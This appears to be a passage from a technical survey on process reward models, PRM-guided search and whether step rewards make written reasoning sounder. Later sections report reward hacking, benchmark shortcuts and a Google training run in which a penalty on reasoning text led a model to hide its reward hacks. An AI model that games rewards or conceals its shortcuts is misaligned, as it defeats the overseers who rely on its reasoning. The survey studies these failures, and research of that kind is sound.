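Potential-based shaping can't improve the ranking of prefixes. Every prefix in a search begins with the same problem, s₀, and earns no outcome reward before it ends. With γ = 1, its accumulated reward after t steps is

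Φ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₀) is the same for every prefix, so ranking prefixes by accumulated reward gives the same order as ranking them by potential. After the miscount, the counting solution has a total of 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125, and a competing prefix with a success rate of 0.50 has a total of +0.25. The gap is 0.375 whether measured by accumulated reward or by potential. A discount would multiply Φ(sₜ) by γᵗ, which doesn't change the order of prefixes with the same number of steps.

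Shaping also doesn't help a search choose among finished solutions. They all have the same shaping total, −Φ(s₀), and the outcome reward that would distinguish them is unknown. The search has to use the scorer's rating of the finished text, a term that shaping must leave out during training.

Other formulas do change the ranking, such as the mix of success rate and progress that Setlur and colleagues used with their process advantage verifiers. Adding up raw step scores also changes it, usually for the worse. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), using a PRM to choose among eight finished solutions gave the right answer 72.7% of the time with the last step's score and 67.6% with the sum, which favours solutions with more steps.

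### How a beam search can lose the right branch

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, describe a typical PRM-guided beam search. It has two settings, the number of candidates N and the number of continuations M for each survivor:

1. The model writes N possible first steps.
2. The PRM scores each one.
3. The search keeps the N/M prefixes with the highest scores.
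4. The model writes M next steps for each survivor, which brings the number back to N, and the search returns to the scoring.

The search stops when the solutions are complete or after 40 rounds. It then adds up the PRM's scores for all solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

The table applies this to the counting problem with N = 4 and M = 2. The numbers are invented, and the policy never corrects a flawed plan.

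| First step | True success rate | PRM score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the multiples of 3 and of 5, subtract those of 15 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Dropped |
| Add the multiples of 3 and of 5 | 0 | 0.80 | Kept |
| Add the multiples of 3, of 5 and of 15 | 0 | 0.70 | Kept |
| Take half of 100 as an estimate | 0 | 0.20 | Dropped |

The two survivors lead to 53 and 59, so the search can no longer find the right answer, however accurate the PRM's later scores are. If the model had completed each of the four openings once, one of the solutions would have been correct half the time. Best-of-4 could then have chosen it if the PRM scored the finished solutions correctly.

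### Tree search can go back

Monte Carlo tree search can recover from an early scoring error. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) notes that a learned value can guide which prefix the search selects, how it expands that prefix, or what it passes back up the tree. In the version Cinquin and colleagues tested, the model completes a solution from the selected prefix, the PRM scores the completed solution, and every prefix on the path keeps the average of the scores it has received.

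Suppose the search has tried the flawed plan, which omits the subtraction, nine times with an average score of 0.60, and the sound plan once with a score of 0.40. The selection rule adds a bonus for rarely tried steps. With the constant c at 0.5, the flawed plan's total is 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 and the sound plan's is 0.40 + 0.76 = 1.16, so the search returns to the sound plan.

This helps only if the PRM scores the better solutions higher once they are complete. If it also scores finished solutions with the answer 53 above those with 47, further visits reinforce the wrong plan. Wei and colleagues explain that the classical search algorithm A* is guaranteed to find an optimal path, if there is one, as long as its estimate never overstates the remaining cost. The equivalent for reasoning would be a scorer that never underrates a good prefix, and no PRM is guaranteed to do that.

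### When search first beat plain sampling

In experiments that shaped later work, Snell and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on the 500 problems in MATH500, with budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. They trained their own PRM on rollout labels because one trained on PRM800K was easy to exploit, even with best-of-N.

With small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N. As the budget grew, its advantage shrank, and it often became less accurate than best-of-N. *Lookahead search*, which writes up to three more steps before scoring a prefix, generally did worse than both for the same amount of computation, although the extra steps should have made each score more accurate.

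Problem difficulty explained much of the pattern. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, larger budgets made beam search worse. On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest group no method made much progress. On easy problems, the model's ordinary solutions are mostly right, so searching for higher scores can improve little and can select text that the PRM scores too highly. Some of the solutions the search found ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long.

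Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty performed about as well as best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. This doesn't count the computation needed to estimate difficulty, which in these experiments took far more samples than the search itself. Snell and colleagues also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger at equal total computation, including pretraining. Giving the small model more computation at inference often worked better on easier problems, while the larger model did better on the hardest ones.

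### More candidates, more errors to exploit

A larger search gives the scorer more chances to be wrong. Suppose 5% of candidate steps are flawed but score higher than every sound one, and the beam keeps eight prefixes. With 64 candidates, about three of these flawed steps enter the beam, which leaves room for five others. With 256 candidates, there are about 13, enough to fill the beam.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found this kind of decline with two 7-billion-parameter models. They compared beam search with repeated sampling on *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. To score prefixes, beam search used either a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data or a value model trained on outcome labels to predict a prefix's success rate. The table shows how many percentage points search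 was ahead of or behind repeated sampling on MATH for DeepSeekMath 7B.

| Scorer | Finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

The losses were even larger on difficulty levels the scorers had not seen in training. Generating more candidates while keeping the beam at eight didn't help, and sometimes lowered coverage.

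Comparing methods by the number of finished solutions favors search, because the model wrote eight candidate steps for each prefix that search kept. Measuring coverage, however, puts beam search at a disadvantage. Its 32 solutions may share one or two openings, and so cover fewer approaches than 32 independent attempts even if the scorer is good. Coverage matters most when something such as a proof checker can identify the correct solution afterwards. When the answer is unknown, a user still has to pick one of the 32. These differences may explain why Snell and colleagues, who measured the accuracy of the chosen answer, found that search helped on fairly hard problems.

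Yu and colleagues examined the failures of searches guided by the value model. In 77–89% of them, the language model had written a valid prefix at every step, but the value model had pruned all the valid ones at some point. On MATH, they counted a prefix as valid if any of 16 rollouts from it succeeded. A prefix with a true success rate of only 5% passes that test 56% of the time, so in some of these failures it was reasonable to prune the valid prefixes because they were unlikely to succeed.

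Two remedies that rely less on the scorer improved the selection. One samples the survivors at random, with a preference for high scores, instead of always taking the top eight. This raised the chance that at least one valid prefix survived by up to about 12 percentage points. On MATH, the gain was largest with the weakest preference tested, which comes close to ignoring the scores. This is probably because eight randomly chosen prefixes differ more from one another than the top eight do, and only one has to be valid. The other remedy completes each prefix once and has the same model score the finished solution. It raised the chance that a valid prefix survived by 1.7 points on MATH and by 6.0 points on problems of an unfamiliar difficulty.

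### Search against voting and selection

Cinquin and colleagues made one of the broadest comparisons, with 23 sets of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the steps, and the PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of eight solutions | 71.4% |
| Best-of-8 by the PRM's last score | 72.7% |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% |
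| Beam search with four prefixes | 71.8% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of eight solutions correct | 79.8% |

Best-of-8 was significantly better than majority voting, though only by 1.3 points. Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search differed significantly from best-of-8, but both generated considerably more tokens. Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring prefix in the tree and stops at the first complete solution. It therefore relies on the PRM more than any other method here, and it performed by far the worst.

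Cinquin and colleagues attribute these results to unreliable scores for early steps. The PRM's score correlated with whether the answer was correct at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even a perfect scorer would show some of that drop, because early steps don't determine how the solution will end. Either way, early scores are weak grounds for discarding a branch during search. The PRM was also less accurate on kinds of problems outside its training data.

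*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (September 2026) found a larger disadvantage for step-by-step guidance in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. On 1,319 school-level problems, using an ORM to choose among 32 finished solutions gave 82.7% accuracy, up from 43.1% for a single solution. PRM guidance with matched computation was 10 points behind the ORM at a budget of 8 and nearly 13 behind at 32. Diffusion models may be especially hard to guide this way because their half-finished text has gaps throughout.

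Greedy search, which keeps only the step a PRM scores highest each time, has produced opposite results in two papers on models that reason about images. In *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025), it consistently beat best-of-N selection with the same PRM and number of samples. In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), a similar search was the worst of three ways to use a PRM, and on one set of puzzles it did worse than the unguided model. The first paper's model had learned to write in a structured format with clearly separated steps, which may make its steps easier to score.

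Even when a process reward model (PRM) only chooses among finished solutions, it doesn't always beat majority voting. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the two methods on seven logic benchmarks, with eight solutions per problem. With a Qwen model, the PRM averaged 61.5% and voting 54.0%. With a Llama model, the paper reports averages of 59.1% for the PRM and 57.4% for voting, but the seven voting scores it lists average 60.9%, and voting scored higher than the PRM on four of the benchmarks.

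*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) uses the extra computation to check solutions rather than guide the search. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes many complete solutions and then checks each one repeatedly. Accuracy rose most when the number of solutions and the number of checks grew together. On AIME problems, the number of solutions limited accuracy because correct ones were rare.

### Search that produces training data

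Search is safer during training, when researchers can use known answers to correct the scorer. In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Monte Carlo tree search to generate solutions to 747,000 problems with known answers. At each step, the model writes a line of reasoning along with Python code, and the search discards any candidate whose code fails to run.

A finished solution scores +1 if its answer is correct and −1 otherwise. The search adds this score to every step on the path, and a step's Q-value is its total divided by its number of visits. If a share p of the solutions that pass through a step are correct, this comes to

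Q = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The Q-value is therefore a measured success rate on a different scale. In the counting problem, one rollout in eight succeeds after the miscount, so the Q-value there would be −0.75.

The method runs in four rounds. After each one, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on the two correct solutions to each problem with the highest average Q-values, and trained a new scorer. From the third round, the scorer supplied a starting value for each new step. They still scored finished solutions against the answer key, so a wrong prediction could waste part of the search but couldn't put a wrong answer into the training data.

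Their scorer, the *process preference model*, learns from pairs. For a given prefix, they took the two next steps with the highest Q-values and the two with the lowest, requiring that the former led to correct answers and the latter to wrong ones. Training minimizes

−log σ( r(better step) − r(worse step) )

where r is the model's score and σ is the sigmoid function. The model has to learn only which step is better, and noisy Q-values show that more reliably than they show by how much. Because the two steps share a prefix, subtracting its potential from both would change nothing, so Q-values and advantages produce the same pairs.

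Over the four rounds, the share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60% to 67%, 78% and 90%. In the last round, Guan and colleagues also raised the number of rollouts from 16 to as many as 128 for unsolved problems, so better models explain only part of that round's increase. They inspected 20 of the problems that remained unsolved and found that the answer key was wrong for 19 of them.

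The search produced better training data than simpler methods did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.4% on MATH when fine-tuned on the searched solutions, 73.4% when fine-tuned on correct solutions that an ORM had chosen from 32 samples per problem, and 72.4% when fine-tuned on randomly sampled solutions.

On new problems, the preference model also has to score the finished solutions. The next table shows results for the final policy, with 8 solutions per problem on MATH and 16 on AIME, except in the last row.

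| Method | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, one solution | 78.4% | 26.7% |
| Best-of-N with an ORM | 82.6% | 26.7% |
| Tree search with the preference model | 89.4% | 50.0% |
| Tree search, 64 solutions | 90.0% | 53.3% |

Tree search did much better than best-of-N, but the two methods also used different scorers. On AIME, the ORM's choice among 16 solutions was no better than a single attempt, so the gap may reflect a weak ORM as much as an advantage of search. Increasing the number of solutions from 16 to 64 gained one AIME problem out of 30.

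In another experiment, Guan and colleagues kept the first round's policy and the same search formula, changing only the preference model. Accuracy on MATH rose from 75.2% with the first preference model to 87.0% with the fourth, and accuracy on AIME rose from 10.0% to 43.3%. The gain therefore comes from better values.

### Models that already reason at length

*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) distinguishes *external* scaling, which uses sampling or search, from *internal* scaling, in which the model writes a longer chain of reasoning. A model trained to reason at length does some searching itself, since it can go back, check a step and try another approach. External search adds less to such a model, because dropping a prefix that contains a mistake gains little if the model would have corrected the mistake anyway.

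Search can still let a small model compete with a large one. The same paper reports that Qwen2.5-3B with PRM-guided search was about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model with search beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which use long reasoning, on MATH500 and AIME 2024, with more efficient inference. The best search method depended heavily on the policy, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem, so a developer has to find a suitable combination to get such gains. These comparisons don't show what search would add to o1 or DeepSeek-R1.

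*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applied search to reasoning models, using a 1.5-billion-parameter value model as the scorer. The value model was trained on complete solutions written by a small reasoning model. The search works on blocks of tokens, so there is no need to define a step in a long chain of thought. With DeepSeek models of up to 14 billion parameters, it was more accurate than majority voting, best-of-N or search with existing PRMs, and it needed less computation to match their accuracy. However, the value model learned from only one small model's solutions, and according to the paper, developers will probably have to retrain it as the models that write the solutions change.

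The evidence for search is less favourable without a learned value. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a beam search that ranks prefixes by token probabilities, estimated from sampled continuations, and uses a reward model only for complete responses. It derives an advantage over best-of-N for this method. But Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested beams ranked by the model's own probabilities on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. In eight open models, wider beams left accuracy flat or lowered it. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply once the beam held more than two prefixes. Text that is probable under a model isn't necessarily correct, so this result is weak evidence about search with a good value model.

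Longer reasoning isn't always a better use of the same number of tokens. Agarwal and colleagues compared short and long solutions to the same problems. On the harder half, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 61% of its short solutions and 48% of its long ones, while Qwen3-32B was right in 22% of its short solutions and 45% of its long ones. A long solution may be a sign that the model is struggling, so these figures don't show how making it write more or less would affect its accuracy.

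External search therefore still helps some reasoning models, but the best evidence comes from a value model trained on similar solutions and from generators much smaller than the leading models of late 2026. None of these studies compares search with longer reasoning on the same base model using the same total number of tokens, so they don't show which is the better use of tokens. For a developer who has only a general-purpose PRM, sampling complete solutions and then voting or selecting among them is the safer choice, because a single bad score can't remove the right approach before the model has finished it.

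## Whether dense rewards make written reasoning sounder

A solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps. In the counting problem, a model might count 32 multiples of 3 instead of 33, and 5 multiples of 15 instead of 6. The two mistakes cancel, because 32 + 20 − 5 is still 47, the correct answer. The outcome reward is 1, so GRPO reinforces both miscounts.

Sound written reasoning matters when a student has to learn from the solution, or when a user can only judge an answer by the reasoning behind it. Whether step rewards make that reasoning sounder depends on what they measure.

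### Reasoning errors behind correct answers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first broad comparison. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems in several ways. For most versions, human raters checked 200 solutions with correct final answers. The reasoning error rate is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

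Some versions of the model started with five worked examples in the prompt, and others were first fine-tuned on human-written solutions. Further training repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own solutions, selected using the answer key, an ORM, or a PRM trained on human step labels. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

| Start | Further training on | Selection by | Wrong answers | Reasoning errors |
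|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Answer key | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | – | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five examples | Answer key | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | – | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Answer key | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

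The first two versions gave nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the one trained on the answer key made more reasoning errors. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses 6 a day. That version wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

Rewarding the model with an outcome reward model (ORM) instead of the answer key during training cut reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%, although the ORM had learned only from final answers. The ORM's step scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that models find it easier to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer internally.

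The paper's best-known result, a fall in reasoning errors from 14.0% to 3.4%, doesn't measure the effect of step rewards. The 14.0% came from an earlier 540-billion-parameter model that had only a prompt, and the 3.4% came from the best version in the table, which used human solutions and an ORM. The last three rows are a closer test of step rewards, and they show no clear difference between training signals. In those rows, the policy had learned from human solutions and a reward model picked its output, and about 4% of correct answers had faulty reasoning whichever signal the policy had trained on.

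The ratings are also noisy. The 19.8% figure is an average across raters. It would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one were enough.

Sounder reasoning did help, however, when the model could decline to answer. When it skipped the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident, wrong answers fell to about a fifth for the version trained on human solutions, but only to about a third for the one trained on the answer key. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model's confidence estimates are more accurate when the steps are reliable. They also warn that mathematics may favour outcome rewards, because a wrong step there usually leads to a wrong answer.

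### When outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

That link between steps and answers is the basis of a theorem by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Let p be the share of a model's solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound one reaches the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

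sound: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ  unsound: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training on outcomes alone makes sound reasoning more likely.

With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, sound solutions average +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. But an unsound solution that happens to be right still receives +1.69, and a bad habit that yields the right answer half the time averages +0.55, because the group as a whole succeeds only 26% of the time. Under the theorem, some kinds of bad reasoning can therefore spread while bad reasoning as a whole declines. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that even the assumption α > β may not hold when a model's biases happen to produce right answers.

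To measure soundness, they use a stricter version of Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts is correct. *CoT-Pass@K* also requires a correct chain of thought. If G attempts include D with both a correct answer and sound reasoning, it is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. If four of eight attempts are correct but only one is also sound, Pass@2 is 79% and CoT-Pass@2 is 25%.

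Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after outcome-only training. On Pass@K, the base model caught up as K grew, which others had taken as a sign that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third benchmark with many physics problems.

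Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model to grade the reasoning in each solution several times, and checked some of the grades by hand. A model of this size might give the trained model higher grades for writing more complete solutions, so the gap could be partly due to style.

They also tracked soundness in a training run of their own. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those solutions still had flaws. On hard questions, accuracy rose faster than soundness.

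Samineni (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, found a similarly partial improvement using a measure based on first-order logic. Training with outcome rewards reduced errors in individual steps, most of all on problems that only the trained model solved. Samineni stresses that steps can be consistent with one another without forming a valid proof.

Smaller models trained on simpler tasks did worse. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles and equations. On five tasks trained with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, the reasoning remained uninformative and didn't reflect how the model reached its answer. For a number puzzle, the entire chain of thought was that the player needs to solve the puzzle. An outcome reward doesn't encourage useful written steps if the model can produce the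 answer without them.

### Shortcuts on science benchmarks

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, an audit from August 2026, Ren, Zhai and colleagues found more shortcuts on harder problems than on easier ones. They looked for solutions that replace the step a problem is meant to test with guessing, numerical search, partial enumeration or a remembered formula. Three language models voted on each solution without seeing the reference answer.

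The judges flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Among correct answers to the two harder sets, the share with shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

These rates are approximate. On 300 expert-labelled solutions, the judges agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. They missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. With those error rates, however, the judges would undercount shortcuts only where more than about 30% of solutions really are shortcuts, and would overcount them below that. The low rate on easy problems shows that false alarms are much rarer than 17% there.

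A shortcut in this sense can be sound. One problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and found the primes. This counts as a shortcut in the audit because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so multiplying the six primes proves that the answer is right. Other shortcuts are plainly unsound, such as extending a pattern from a few examples without an argument.

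The audit also bears on Wen and colleagues' condition that sound reasoning must succeed more often than unsound reasoning. The audit's figures imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro's shortcut solutions were right 26% of the time and its other solutions 47%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rates were 43% and 42%, so an outcome reward would hardly have favoured derivations over shortcuts. These figures pool many problems, while the theorem requires the condition to hold for each one.

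Telling models to avoid shortcuts, and allowing them to give up, showed how much their scores depended on shortcuts. Under the strictest instructions, the share of shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, with models declining to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. On competition mathematics, one version of the instructions raised the share of correct, shortcut-free answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some models could have derived answers that they had reached by a shortcut.

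Ren and colleagues didn't compare training methods, so their audit can't show that outcome rewards caused the shortcuts or that step rewards would remove them. It does suggest that PRMs designed to identify the first error could miss shortcuts, because every step of a shortcut can be correct.

### Progress and correctness reward different text

The solution with two cancelling miscounts shows how differently step rewards can treat unsound reasoning. The success rates are again invented, and the final sum counts as correct because it follows from the earlier steps.

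| Step | Correct? | Success rate after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Sound plan | Yes | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 2 Miscount: 32 multiples of 3 | No | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| 3 Second miscount: 20 multiples of 5, 5 of 15 | No | 0.95 | +0.825 |
| 4 32 + 20 − 5 = 47 | Yes | 1 | +0.05 |

A progress reward penalizes the first miscount but gives the second one the largest reward in the solution, because it makes the correct answer, 47, likely. The sentence about two days in a day would get a reward of roughly zero, since it hardly affects the answer. Progress rewards should therefore discourage only mistakes that lead to wrong answers.

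The invariance theorem leads to the same conclusion, since two policies with equal accuracy remain tied under exact potential-based shaping even if only one of them reasons soundly. Shaping may produce sooner whatever soundness the outcome reward favours, but it adds no preference for sound reasoning. If the potential is the success rate of a forced answer and each step is rewarded for its own change in that rate, shaping could even be harmful, because a model that simply asserts the right answer raises the rate to nearly 1 and earns most of the available reward.

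A reward for correctness gives both miscounts a low score whatever the final answer, so it can favour sound reasoning directly. How strongly it does so depends on its weight. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) defines the process reward as the share of steps that are correct and mixes it with the outcome reward:

R = λ · R_process + (1 − λ) · R_outcome

The solution in the table has two correct steps out of four and the right answer. Suppose another solution has three correct steps out of four but a wrong answer because of an error in the final sum. With λ = 0.9, the first earns 0.55 and the second 0.68. With λ = 0.5, the first earns 0.75 and the second 0.38, so the solution with fewer correct steps earns more. A fully sound and correct solution earns 1 in either case.

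Experiments suggest that rewards based on the reasoning can make it sounder. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) deals with solutions that jump to the right answer without a valid derivation. A learned model scores each solution's reasoning against a rubric written for that problem. Training on these scores beat outcome-only training on four mathematics benchmarks, with especially large gains when the reasoning also had to be correct. It also reduced the unexplained jumps by 71%. The rubric score covers the whole solution, so a reward doesn't have to be dense to improve soundness, though it does have to depend on the reasoning.

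That dependence is also a weakness, because any scorer that judges the text can reward writing that only looks sound, just as some PRMs came to reward padding and empty solutions.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Scoring the text can also make it less useful as a record of what a model does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61%, but the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

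Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage with more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training. If that increase reflects the number of shortcuts, shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared, so most of the fall would then come from the model writing less about its shortcuts rather than taking fewer.

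In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, such mentions stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Extending this result to step rewards is an extrapolation, because the penalty targeted shortcuts and didn't score the steps of a derivation. A PRM, a rubric model or a language-model judge also computes its reward from the text. If it gives a low score to a step where the policy admits to guessing, the policy can raise its reward by guessing less or by no longer admitting it, and the score alone doesn't show which has happened. The risk of hidden guesses should be smaller for a proof, where the text is the product and a reader can check whether it holds, than for an agent's private reasoning,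 which developers use as evidence of what the agent did.

Rewards computed from rollout success don't depend on the wording in this way. Two prefixes that lead to the right answer equally often have the same value, even if only one mentions a guess. The run without visible reasoning fits this expectation, but it is only one run and didn't use rollout-based step rewards. Such rewards also wouldn't discourage the shortcut itself, because the steps leading to it count as progress if the checker accepts its result.

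The important difference is what computes the reward during training, not where its labels came from. A PRM trained on rollout labels, like *Math-Shepherd*'s, predicts success from the text, so wording can still change its scores. Measuring the success rate with fresh rollouts removes the incentive to choose wording that raises a PRM's score. The reward can still affect the text, since training with forced answers shortened solutions. A shorter chain of thought may leave less to check, even if nothing in training penalized its content.
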